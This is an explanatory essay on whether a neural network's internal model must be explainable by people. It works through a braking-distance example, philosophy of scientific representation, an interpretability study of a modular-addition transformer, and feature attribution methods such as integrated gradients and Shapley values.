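# When does a learned system have a model? Whether people must be able to explain how its inputs change its outputs

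## What a model, a learned system and input-output sensitivity are

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Nearly all the learned systems under debate today are neural networks. A network that forecasts the weather or plays a board game may carry information about the air or the board in its internal activity, and many researchers would then say that it has a model of them. Others would not call this a model until people can explain how the system's inputs change its outputs, such as why a slightly warmer sea in the starting data gives heavier rain in the forecast. The question is whether a network can have a perfectly good model that nobody can explain in this way.

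In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Neuroscientists later found cells in rats' brains whose firing tracks the animal's location. AI researchers now use the phrase "world model" for so many different things that the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what one is, what it should predict or how to build one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe heated conversations in which it is unclear what people are arguing about. This is partly because "model" has at least three meanings in this area, and a system can have a model in one sense but not in the others.

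### Three things that people call a model

In its broadest sense, a model is the fitted function, the whole mapping from inputs to outputs that a system computes after training. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as any fixed function f_θ(x) that takes an input x and returns a prediction, where θ stands for the numbers set by earlier data. Newton's law of gravity is a model in this sense, and so is every trained network. They hold that learned models differ from classical ones only in size, and they treat interpretability as a separate question about a model that already exists. Under this definition, difficulty explaining a system is not a reason to say that it lacks a model.

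An internal model is narrower than the fitted function and sits inside the network. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner whose network takes in camera pictures of the living room and sends commands to the motors. The fitted function is the whole route from picture to command. The network has an internal model of the room if some of its activity along the way corresponds to the robot's position on a simple floor plan, and the motor commands depend on that position. Li and colleagues turn this into a formal definition, with conditions that rule out trivial cases. A system can perform well without an internal model. They point out that a program could easily be written to predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game.

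These two meanings conflict in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. There, a "world model" is often a whole network built to predict the next state of the environment, and Li and colleagues note that such a network need not contain a world model in their sense. According to the Shanghai team, some researchers want a world model for understanding, through compact internal states that expose the objects, relations and mechanisms behind what the system observes. Others judge it by how well it predicts future states, and can accept internal states that people find hard to interpret. The team puts understanding first because, it argues, a system could generate plausible futures and still be a poor basis for scientific reasoning or for controlling a robot.

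A scientific model is different again, because people reason with it. Examples include a scale model of a bridge and the equations for two bodies that pull on each other. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, counts something as a scientific model if scientists take it to be a model or use it as one. Models that represent something resemble or correspond to a target, the part of the world the model is about. Duede contrasts this with how AI researchers and neuroscientists use "representation", which is usually to mean a pattern of activity that helps produce behaviour, whether or not any scientist reasons with it.

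The question about explanation concerns internal models, but many of the arguments about it draw on scientific models. Scientists build models to think with, so a scientific model that no person could follow would look like a failure. It is much less clear whether the same expectation applies to the activity inside a network. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, describes a spectrum of models that Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed. The weakest is a lookup table, which holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map of the solar system can show which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show how the planets will stand relative to one another at different times. Only a simulator that includes gravity can help answer how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Mitchell observes that these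 are all tools, and that a tool is useful only to a user who can use it. Nobody understands very well what acts as the user when the model is inside a brain or a machine. In a network, the likeliest candidate is the rest of the network, meaning the later layers, which turn the activity into an output without any person's help.

### Inputs, weights and activity

A simple neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a list of numbers. The first layer holds the input. To compute each number in the next layer, the network multiplies the numbers in the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest alone. The last layer gives the output. During training, the network is given examples, and its weights and constants are repeatedly adjusted to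 reduce its errors. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, but the numbers in the middle layers change with every input. These numbers are the network's activity, and an internal model would have to be found there.

Even a small network has far more weights than inputs. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained a small network on the shape of a ring doughnut. It takes three inputs, the coordinates of a point in space, and has 4,481 weights, counting the constants as weights.

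The word "parameter" can therefore be confusing. Engineers use it for quantities such as speed and friction, while machine-learning researchers who count a network's parameters mean its weights. An input parameter is a value that someone supplies, such as the speed of a car. Whether a quantity is an input or a parameter set in advance depends partly on how people set up the problem. In Newton's law of gravitation, Gambhir and colleagues treat the gravitational constant as the only free parameter, which measurement fixes in advance. The masses and the distance between them are then the inputs, since they vary from case to case.

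The inputs to a learned system nearly always stand for something that people recognise, but its weights mostly don't. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate this with an imaginary researcher who predicts the mathematics grades of students in Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20. The researcher first fits a straight line, in which the predicted grade is 10.46 plus 0.77 for every point by which the student's grade in Portuguese exceeds the average. Here 10.46 is the prediction for a student with an average grade in Portuguese, and 0.77 measures how strongly the two grades go together. A three-layer network that uses all the available information about the students cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but a large value for one of its weights may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged,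 depending on the rest of the network. It still makes sense to ask how the predicted grade changes when a student's grade in Portuguese goes up.

### A braking car

That last question is about input-output sensitivity: how much, and in which direction, the output changes when an input parameter changes. Braking distance makes a convenient example. On a level road, a car that brakes hard covers a distance of roughly

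d = v²/(2μg)

before it stops, where v is its speed at the start, μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula comes from setting the car's energy of motion, ½mv², equal to the energy that friction takes out over the distance d, which is μmgd. The mass m cancels. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with μ = 0.7 and g = 9.81 m/s², the car needs 29.1 m.

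The derivative of d with respect to speed is v/(μg), or 2.91 m for each extra metre per second. It is the slope of the curve at one point, so strictly it holds only for tiny steps. For an increase from 20 to 22 m/s it predicts 5.8 m of extra distance, but the formula gives 6.1 m because the curve steepens as the speed rises. The gap can be much larger. Halving the friction to 0.35, as a wet road might, doubles the distance to 58.2 m, an increase of 29.1 m, whereas the derivative with respect to friction predicts an increase of only 14.6 m. The wet road also doubles the sensitivity to speed. Anyone who quotes a sensitivity therefore has to specify the starting point, the size of the step and what happened to the other inputs.

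Now imagine three systems that give the same braking distances. The first is a short program that applies the formula. The second is a lookup table that stores an answer for every whole-number speed from 0 to 50 m/s at each of 19 friction values, 969 entries in all. The third is a neural network trained on those entries until it reproduced them all.

All three have sensitivities that anyone can compute. School calculus is enough for the program. The table has no values between its entries, so it has no derivative, but we can still measure finite changes. Its distance is 29.12 m at 20 m/s and 32.11 m at 21 m/s, a difference of 2.99 m. For the network, the software that trains it can also compute the derivative of its output with respect to any input. Freeborn explains that the common kind of network builds its curves from straight pieces. If the pieces in this one meet at whole-number speeds,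 its slope is 2.99 from 20 to 21 m/s, while the formula's slope rises from 2.91 to 3.06. Two systems can therefore agree on every distance in the table and still respond slightly differently to a small change in speed.

All three compute a fitted function, but it is easy to disagree about which of them has a model of braking. The program looks like the simple case, though someone could object that the model belongs to the physicist who derived the formula and that the program only does arithmetic. Many people would deny that the table has a model, as Li and colleagues do with tic-tac-toe. Freeborn's account supports this, because a table grows with the number of cases it covers, whereas a description that captures a real regularity, like the braking formula, stays short however many cases it covers.

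Freeborn cites experiments from 2017 in which large networks fitted completely random labels without error, so a network with a few thousand weights might well store the 969 distances. Or it might have learned an internal quantity that behaves like the square of the speed. Its answers on the 969 cases would be the same in both cases, and anyone who judges by those answers alone has to give all three systems the same verdict.

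### Computing, predicting and explaining a sensitivity

A person can compute a sensitivity by running the system, changing an input, running it again and subtracting the first output from the second. This works on both the lookup table and a network with billions of weights, and it takes no understanding of either.

Predicting a sensitivity means working out what a change will do before running anything. Someone who remembers that braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed can tell that ten per cent more speed means 21 per cent more distance, so going from 20 to 22 m/s adds about 6 m. The philosopher Henk de Regt treats this sort of ability as a mark of understanding. On de Regt's account, which *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises, scientists understand a theory if they can reason qualitatively about its consequences without exact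 calculation. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) takes a similar view but warns that people can feel they understand something when they don't. Newton's law of gravitation easily meets de Regt's criterion. The force is proportional to the gravitational constant, so, as Gambhir and colleagues point out, a physicist can judge roughly what a larger constant would do without a detailed computation.

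Nobody can do the same by reading through 4,481 weights. A person might still learn to predict a network's outputs by watching what it does, but that would work just as well on the lookup table, whose answers follow the square law even though the law appears nowhere in its workings.

An explanation of a sensitivity has to give the reason for its value. Suppose two cars are side by side, one at 20 m/s and the other at 22 m/s, when they brake at the same moment. Both lose speed at the same rate, so the faster car stays 2 m/s faster for the 2.91 seconds the slower one takes to stop, and gets 5.8 m ahead. It is then still moving at 2 m/s and needs another 0.3 m to stop, which makes the total difference in stopping distance 6.1 m. The derivative gives only 5.8 m because it leaves out the last 0.3 m. A driver who had memorized the square law could predict stopping distances perfectly without knowing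 any of this.

The story of the two cars explains braking, but it may or may not explain the network. Gambhir and colleagues distinguish interpretability, which concerns a system's inner workings and how it reaches its output, from explainability, which concerns whether people can connect those workings with what they already know about the subject. The table's inner workings are trivial. Its answer changes because one cell holds 29.12 and the next holds 32.11. The story shows why those are the right numbers to store, but it plays no part in how the table produces them. Somebody would have to look inside the network to find out whether anything there matches the story.

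Explanations also differ in depth. As Freeborn tells the history of astronomy, Tycho Brahe had accurate positions for the planets and could interpolate between them. Kepler derived the positions from ellipses, Newton derived the ellipses from an inverse-square force, and Gauss traced the inverse square to a field that spreads out evenly in three dimensions. The story of the two cars relies on friction without explaining it, much as Kepler relied on the ellipse. Anyone who insists that people be able to explain a sensitivity needs to say how deep the explanation must go.

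It also matters who has to give the explanation. Freeborn describes a physicist who catches a ball, adjusting to its flight in a fraction of a second without solving any equations. Freeborn takes this to show that the physicist's brain stores a model of the trajectory, and calls the understanding tacit because the physicist can't put it into symbols. The physicist's hand responds correctly to a faster ball, and although the physicist can't say how, a physiologist with good enough instruments might be able to work out why the hand moves as it does.

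## The claim that a model must be explainable, and the arguments for and against it

Freeborn credits the ball-catching physicist's brain with a model of the ball's flight, although the physicist can't put it into words. Under the stricter explainability criterion, a learned system has a model of a target only if people can explain its input-output sensitivity. For each input parameter that matters, somebody must be able to explain why changing it moves the output in the direction and by the amount that it does. This is a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, so a system could meet it and still lack a model for some other reason.

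People who accept the criterion can mean different things by it. Suppose somebody has sealed a clockwork orrery in a box, with a date dial on the outside and a small window that shows where Mars will be. On the definition reading, explainability is part of what a model is, so whatever gears are inside, the box contains no model unless someone can explain why turning the dial changes the answer as it does. On the evidence reading, the box may well contain a model, but nobody can know this until they can explain how the dial affects the answer. On the use reading, the box may contain a model, and people may even know that it does, but a navigator shouldn't steer by it until someone can give the explanation.

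The definition reading is the most ambitious of these, and most of the arguments bear on it.

### An argument for the definition reading

The best case for it runs as follows:

1. A model is something that a user reasons with about a target.
2. Reasoning with a model requires the user to grasp how changes in the model lead to changes in its results.
3. Nobody has this grasp of a large neural network.
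4. So the internal activity of a large neural network is not a model.

The philosophical work that supports the first two premises is about scientific models and scientific understanding, not the inside of neural networks. Much of the argument depends on whether its claims also apply to these networks.

One argument that a model needs a user is that resembling a target may not be enough to represent it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across sand and leaves a trail that happens to look like Winston Churchill. Putnam denied that the trail is a picture of Churchill, because the ant had never seen him and didn't intend to draw anyone. Shared mathematical structure has a similar problem. *Scientific Representation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the same mathematics describes a pendulum and a certain electrical circuit. The equations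 alone don't determine which of the two they are about, so it seems that somebody has to decide.

Giere (2008), in *An Agent-Based Conception of Models and Scientific Representation*, describes representation in terms of agents who intend to use a model to represent a part of the world for some purpose. Resemblance still matters, but the scientists choose which resemblances to claim. If the claim turns out to be false, their model is a bad one, but it is still a model.

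R. I. G. Hughes, another philosopher of science, divides the use of a model into three activities. The user takes parts of the model to denote things in the world, works out a result inside the model, and interprets that result as a claim about the world. With the braking formula, v denotes the speed of the car, the algebra gives 29.1, and the user interprets this as 29.1 metres of road.

Suárez's *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* sets two conditions for a model to represent a target. The model must direct an informed user's attention to the target, and whether it does depends on how people intend to use the model. It must also allow competent and informed people to draw specific inferences about the target, though their conclusions don't have to be true. Suárez illustrates the second condition with a sheet of paper that stands for the sea and two pens that stand for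 ships. The pens can collide, so a person can infer that the ships might. If the pens stood for the sea and the paper for the ships, a person couldn't draw that inference.

The main support for the premise about grasp comes from work on understanding. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2003) proposed a general criterion for when a scientific theory is intelligible. In a later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt described this criterion as the ability to see a theory's consequences without exact calculation.

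The philosopher Alison Hills asks for more. On Hills's account, which Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, sets out in full, a person understands why something is the case if they correctly believe what explains it and have six abilities. Take a car that stopped in 29.1 m because it braked from 20 m/s on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7. Someone who understands why can

- follow another person's explanation of the 29.1 m;
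- explain it in their own words;
- infer the 29.1 m from the speed and the friction;
- infer what follows from slightly different facts, such as 35.2 m from a speed of 22 m/s;
- give the right explanation when told that the car took 29.1 m;
- give the right explanation for a slightly different result, such as 35.2 m.

The fourth of these abilities amounts to working out how the result changes when an input does, which is very close to what the explainability criterion requires. Together with the ability to explain in one's own words, it covers nearly all of the criterion. If people need abilities like these to reason with a model, they cannot reason with a model that nobody can explain.

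The premise about ignorance is a factual claim, and many researchers agree with it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes neural networks as grown rather than built, and concludes that researchers typically don't know how their networks perform a given task. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), interpreting networks with billions of parameters is still unsolved.

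### Whether the user has to be a person

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus, now called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Different cells respond to different spots, so a researcher who records from enough of them can work out where the rat is. In 2020 Robinson and colleagues used light to activate a small number of place cells in mice moving through a virtual environment, which was enough to bias what the mice did in a memory task. The activity matters to the animal because the rest of its brain responds to it, whether or not a researcher records it.

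If place cells are part of a model, its user is the rest of the brain, and rats had such models long before 1971. The later layers of a neural network play a similar role, since they act on what the earlier layers compute. Both cases differ from Putnam's ant, whose next steps don't depend on the trail's likeness to Churchill.

The later layers only multiply and add, but that doesn't settle whether they reason, since a rat's neurons only pass on electrical and chemical signals. The answer depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means drawing conclusions that one could state and defend, rats don't do it with their place cells, nor do networks with their activity. Both may do it if it means getting from information about the target to a result that suits the target, and no person has to be involved.

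Requiring a user also raises a more general problem. Callender and Cohen, in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, argue that scientific models get their power to represent from something more basic, usually the mental states of the people who use them. If a diagram is about a bridge because an engineer has thoughts about the bridge, those thoughts must be about the bridge without depending on another user's thoughts, or the explanation would never end. So at least some representations have no user in the sense the argument needs. Callender and Cohen also mention simpler cases, such as tree rings, which represent a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them.

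Hardly anyone would call tree rings a model of the tree's age, so carrying information without the help of a user can't be enough to make something a model. Still, only some representations need a user. A defender of the argument would have to show that the activity in a network is like the engineer's diagram, which needs one, rather than like the engineer's thoughts.

One possible argument is that nothing in a machine has significance until people interpret it. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) takes this view of the text that language models produce. Fenoglio argues that words have meaning within a practice where people commit themselves to claims that others can challenge. A language model can't take on such commitments, so its outputs get their meaning entirely from the people who take them up and assess them.

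Beisbart makes a similar point about a network's internal variables. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and showed that certain variables in it almost exactly matched the values of Newton's gravitational forces. Beisbart accepts the match but denies that the network recognised these values as forces, arguing that they counted as forces only because the researchers interpreted them that way.

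This reply has some merit, since nothing in the network labelled its variables "force". But nothing in a rat's brain labels a cell "north-east corner" either, and the cell still functions. If a model required human interpretation, rats would have had no models of space until O'Keefe and Dostrovsky published a paper about them. Fenoglio could accept that rats have no models in this sense, as they don't make commitments either. That view would be consistent, but it wouldn't support the explainability criterion, because people take up and assess the outputs of language models every day without being able to explain how the outputs arise. If uptake is what counts, an unexplained network can have as much significance as any network can.

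Strict user-based accounts don't single out explainability either. Before any researcher examines a network's internal activity, nobody intends that activity to represent anything, so it isn't a model by Giere's formula. This would be true even if the network were so simple that anyone could explain it. The formula can cover the fitted function, though, because forecasters use whole networks to represent the atmosphere for a purpose. A review of *Inference and Representation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that, on Suárez's view, anything can represent anything else given the right social practice. The forecasters must still be able to draw specific inferences about the weather from the network, and it seems they can do that by running it.

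### Whether running a model is enough

Weather scientists faced this question long before neural networks. Parker recounts in *Simulation and Understanding in the Study of Weather and Climate* that Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed in 1904 to forecast the weather from the laws of physics. Scientists believed the equations but could derive little from them. Lewis Fry Richardson needed more than a month to calculate a six-hour forecast for a small region by hand, and the result was wildly unrealistic. Scientists could find out what their equations implied only when they had digital computers to run simulations.

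Researchers soon learned things from simulations that they couldn't have worked out in their heads. Supercell thunderstorms, for instance, are dangerous to measure from the inside. In the early 1980s researchers simulated them in enough detail to examine the temperature and wind at every grid point, as they would with measurements of a real storm. From these results they developed a new account of why supercells tend to move to the right of the surrounding wind. The simulation was a model of a storm before they had explained its behaviour.

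A 1960 remark by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, which Parker quotes, supports both sides of the argument. Lorenz imagined a perfect numerical simulation of a hurricane and noted that one might still ask why the hurricane formed. Answering that the laws of physics required it wouldn't help much, since everyone knew that before the simulation started. So running a model doesn't by itself explain its results. But Lorenz's imaginary simulation is still as good a model of a hurricane as there could be, even if that question stays open.

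Lenhard (2006) argues in *Surprised by a Nanowire* that researchers who run a simulation many times, vary it and look at pictures of the results can get a feel for how it behaves and learn to control the phenomenon, even when the model itself is opaque to them. This falls short of de Regt's standard, but it seems to be enough to count as reasoning with the model.

A defender of the premise about grasp can fairly answer that somebody wrote the storm simulation. Beisbart stresses that its programmers put in known physics, such as the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, so they at least knew what the simulation assumed about the air. Scientists can train a network without putting in any such knowledge, and then nobody knows what it assumes.

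This difference between simulations and networks is real, but it changes the premise. The requirement is now that someone must know which assumptions went into the model, rather than be able to explain how its inputs change its outputs. Richardson knew the assumptions, but nobody could see their consequences.

The literature on understanding also gives the premise only limited support. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that de Regt's criterion gives only a sufficient condition. A theory is intelligible to scientists who can see its consequences without calculation, but it may also be intelligible to scientists who can't. De Regt and Dieks also hold that intelligibility depends on context and can change over time. This makes sense because intelligibility concerns how a theory suits the people who use it. It would be strange to say the same of the network's internal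 activity, which for a given input stays the same whoever is looking.

Hills's list of what it takes to understand why something happened raises a different difficulty, because it includes a correct belief about the explanation. Models can be wrong, but if having a model required everything on the list, a mistaken model would not be a model at all, a result that Giere and Suárez took care to avoid. A defender could keep the abilities on the list and drop the requirement that the belief be correct, but would then need a separate argument that having a model requires abilities Hills proposed as conditions for understanding why something happened.

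### Whether anybody understands large networks

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) call it inappropriate at best and malicious at worst to claim that nobody knows how neural networks work. They argue that people know the mechanism because people designed and built these systems. People also know what a network is for and which function it is meant to approximate. Networks do behave in ways that experts can't predict, but so do pendulums and databases, and nobody concludes from this that we don't understand how pendulums work.

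They also argue that people should be able to understand a thousand units in a network if they can understand one. A single unit does roughly the same calculation as logistic regression, a statistical method that every statistician understands. In their view, the part people don't understand is the data that the network has stored in compressed form.

The blogger kripken, who works in neuroscience and computer science, replies using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for studying a system. The computational level concerns the task, the algorithmic level concerns how the system represents information and what steps it takes, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts or the code. Kripken agrees that people understand neural networks at the computational and implementation levels, but argues that they mostly don't at the algorithmic level.

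Kripken gives the example of a chess program. An opponent may know that the program plays chess and have the computer that runs it, but still not know how to beat it. Knowing that its algorithm looks only three moves ahead would help a great deal, because the opponent could then prepare a threat that takes four. Somebody who trains a network to play chess supplies examples and never specifies whether or how far it should look ahead.

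The argument from parts to wholes is weak here, because a single unit can compute only a narrow range of functions, while a large enough network can approximate practically any. The 2025 paper *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* similarly argues that although a neuron does nothing surprising, it is practically impossible to predict from the workings of small networks what larger ones will be able to do. Pointing to the stored data doesn't remove the difficulty either, because how a network has compressed its data is a question about its algorithm. The writer Ted Chiang, whom kripken quotes, observed that the best way to compress a file of a million worked sums would probably be to write a calculator.

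Much of this dispute is about the word "understand", and Guest and colleagues are right that people use it loosely. The explainability criterion is more definite. An engineer working with the braking network, which was trained on 969 cases, knows every weight, the network's purpose, and the table it reproduces, which is everything on Guest and colleagues' list. The engineer can also compute any sensitivity to any precision. But we don't yet know whether the network stored the distances or found something like the square of the speed, and until we do, nobody can explain why its output changes as it does. The objection therefore doesn't refute the premise, provided the premise is about explaining how large networks get their results and not about how they are built.

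### A network that researchers explained

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to add numbers modulo 113. This kind of addition works like a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112, so 50 plus 80 is 17 (130 minus 113). They trained the network on 30 per cent of all possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, and only much later in training began to get the others right.

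Nanda and colleagues then took the finished network apart. They found that it turned each number a into the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w is a whole-number multiple of 2π/113. This is like marking the number's position on a clock face. It combined the two inputs through a formula from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and its counterpart for the sine. It then gave each possible answer c a score that depended on cos(w(a + b − c)). This cosine reaches its highest value, 1, only when c is the correct answer.

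With only one value of w, the closest wrong answers would score cos(2π/113), or 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. The network used five values. The closest wrong answers are different for each value, so adding the scores makes the correct answer stand out. When the researchers deleted these five frequencies from the network's results, its performance collapsed. When they deleted all the others, its performance did not get worse.

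This explanation shows how the inputs change the output, as the criterion requires. Adding 1 to a turns every angle by w, which moves the highest score along by one place, or from 112 back to 0. The explanation also identifies parts that were missing from the knowledge that Guest and colleagues describe. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites a definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The people who built the network knew all its units and connections, but the parts that explain its answers are waves spread across many units, and nobody had designed those waves.

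If the criterion requires that somebody actually has the explanation, then the network had no model until Nanda and colleagues explained it, and it gained one without any change in its weights or answers.

People say that a network has a model partly to account for what it does, such as getting sums right that it never saw in training. The network could do this before anyone had explained it, because of the rotating angles. Describing the angles could still make them a model, just as putting a stone on a pile of paper makes it a paperweight without changing the stone. But researchers would then need another word for what was there already, and they would use it as they now use "internal model".

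The defender can reply that an explanation only has to be possible. Similarly, Suárez holds that a scientific model must have an internal structure that would let informed people draw inferences, but that nobody has to draw them. Suárez contrasts this with Hughes's account, which requires someone to draw the inferences. If an explanation only has to be possible, the network had its model all along, which seems right.

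The relaxed version undermines the rest of the defender's argument, which must now show that nobody could explain how a large network works, not just that nobody can yet. The evidence for the premise about ignorance is reports that researchers typically don't know how networks perform their tasks and that the problem is unsolved. Both were true of the modular-addition network until someone worked out how it operates. Some networks may be too complicated for anyone to explain, but present ignorance doesn't show which ones.

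Even if a network's workings were too complicated for anyone to follow, it would be odd to conclude that it had no model. A person with a much better memory than anyone has now might follow them easily. If people must be able to explain a network for it to have a model, then whether it has one depends on how much people can hold in their heads.

### A lookup table that anyone can explain

The braking table from the previous section raises the opposite question of whether being explainable is enough for a system to have a model. Anyone can fully explain how the table's output changes with its input by pointing to two neighbouring cells, and a physicist can explain why the distances in those cells are right. No neural network of any substantial size is nearly as transparent.

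Yet, as with Li and colleagues' tic-tac-toe table, many people would deny that it has a model, because nothing in it stands for the car's energy or the work that friction does. Explainability is therefore not sufficient for an internal model. This is consistent with the criterion, which sets only a minimum requirement, but a system must then meet some further condition to have a model, most likely one about its internal structure.

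A more awkward problem for the argument is that its own premises make the table a model. An engineer can use the table to represent braking cars and draw specific, correct inferences from it, which satisfies both of Suárez's conditions and Giere's formula. The engineer also understands exactly how a change in speed changes the answer. Now suppose that a network has found an internal quantity that behaves like the square of the speed, and gets new cases right because of it, but nobody has explained how. The argument denies that the network's activity is a model, even though the network, unlike the table, contains something that corresponds to the physics.

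This isn't contradictory, and a road-safety engineer might well prefer the table. But it suggests that the argument is about how useful something is for people to think with, which is a separate question from whether a learned system has an internal model of its target.

### What is left of each reading

The claim that a model must be explainable, read as a definition, holds up only for scientific models in a narrow sense. People can reserve the word "model" for things they can follow and reason with, and a respectable tradition holds that scientific models need users. But the history of weather simulation suggests that users can do a lot of reasoning with a model whose results they can't yet explain. The definition fails for internal models because it either implies that a network gains a model when somebody publishes an explanation, or relies on the unsupported claim that nobody could ever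 explain large networks.

These objections don't affect the use reading, because none of them is about what people should rely on. A hospital could accept that a network has an excellent internal model of the heart and still insist on an explanation before letting it choose a treatment. Whether the hospital should insist depends on the risks and on what other checks are available.

The evidence reading is partly right. Beisbart argues that scientists who have merely trained a network and used it successfully can't tell whether it contains an explanation of what it predicts. The braking network illustrates the problem, since pure storage would give the same answers. Scientists need further evidence to rule out storage, and the work on modular addition is among the most convincing evidence of this kind. But a complete explanation is a demanding standard. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky found that certain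 cells in a rat's brain fired in certain places, which was a good reason to suspect a map, even though they couldn't explain how the brain turns that firing into a path through a maze. Later experiments that switched such cells on made the case much stronger.

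## Measuring how a change in an input shifts the output

People have to measure how an input affects the output before they can explain it. For a single input, they can run the system twice and subtract one output from the other, but real comparisons usually involve several inputs at once. Suppose one car brakes from 20 m/s on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and another brakes from 22 m/s on a damp road with a coefficient of 0.5. The braking formula gives stopping distances of 29.1 m for the first car and 49.3 m for the second. It isn't obvious how much of the 20.2 m difference is due to the speed and how much to the road.

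Researchers have proposed dozens of feature attribution methods for questions like this ("feature" is the machine-learning word for an input). Each method divides an output, or the difference between two outputs, among the inputs. The methods often produce different results, and the braking formula is simple enough that we can see exactly why.

### Slopes at a point and slopes along a path

The gradient is the list of the output's derivatives with respect to each input:

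∇F(x) = (∂F/∂x₁, …, ∂F/∂xₙ)

Here F is the fitted function and x is the list of inputs. The gradient gives the rate at which the output would change if one input moved very slightly. For the car on the dry road, the slopes are 2.91 m per metre per second of speed and −41.6 m per unit of friction. Multiplying them by the actual changes in speed and friction gives 5.8 m and 8.3 m, which leaves 6 m of the difference unexplained. The slopes at the damp-road end give 9.0 m and 19.7 m, which together are over 8 m too much.

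A gradient can also miss an input completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although the output would have been 0 if x had been 0. Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ and adds up the slopes along the straight line from there to x:

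IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With the dry-road car as the baseline, speed accounts for 7.2 m and friction for 13.0 m. These add up to exactly 20.2 m, the total difference in output from the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so it holds for practically any neural network.

However, completeness doesn't determine the split, because other paths satisfy it too. If the speed changed first and then the friction, the shares would be 6.1 m and 14.1 m. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

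### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The popular tool SHAP uses this idea to divide a change in a system's output among its inputs. It averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change.

With two inputs there are only two orders. If the speed changes first, while the road is still dry, it adds 6.1 m. If it changes second, when the road is already damp, it adds 8.6 m. Its Shapley share is the average, 7.3 m. Friction adds 11.6 m if it changes first and 14.1 m if it changes second, so its share is 12.9 m. For n inputs, the formula, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give it in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, is

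φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [val(S ∪ {i}) − val(S)]

S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and val(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have changed. The factorial factor is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S change before input i.

| Rule | Speed | Friction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the dry-road car | 5.8 m | 8.3 m | 14.1 m |
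| Slopes at the damp-road car | 9.0 m | 19.7 m | 28.7 m |
| Speed changes first | 6.1 m | 14.1 m | 20.2 m |
| Friction changes first | 8.6 m | 11.6 m | 20.2 m |
| Integrated gradients | 7.2 m | 13.0 m | 20.2 m |
| Shapley values | 7.3 m | 12.9 m | 20.2 m |

The two figures for speed differ by just under 2.5 m. This difference is the interaction, the extra distance that appears only because both inputs changed. Shapley values split it equally between speed and friction, but this is a convention, and one could equally well report 6.1 m for speed, 11.6 m for friction and the rest for the combination. The interaction also depends on describing the effects as added metres. If they are described as multipliers instead, the higher speed makes the distance 1.21 times as long and the lower friction makes it 1.4 times as long, whichever changes first, so there is no interaction.

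Integrated gradients and Shapley values nearly agree about the cars, but they don't always. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that reaches 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues invented integrated gradients, but they say that preferring one of these results seems somewhat subjective.

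### Baselines and absent inputs

The choice of baseline can matter much more than the choice of method. Suppose we compare the same damp-road car with one that brakes from 10 m/s on the dry road and stops in 7.3 m. The Shapley share of speed is now 33.6 m and that of friction is 8.5 m, although friction mattered more in the earlier comparison. Both answers are correct for their baselines.

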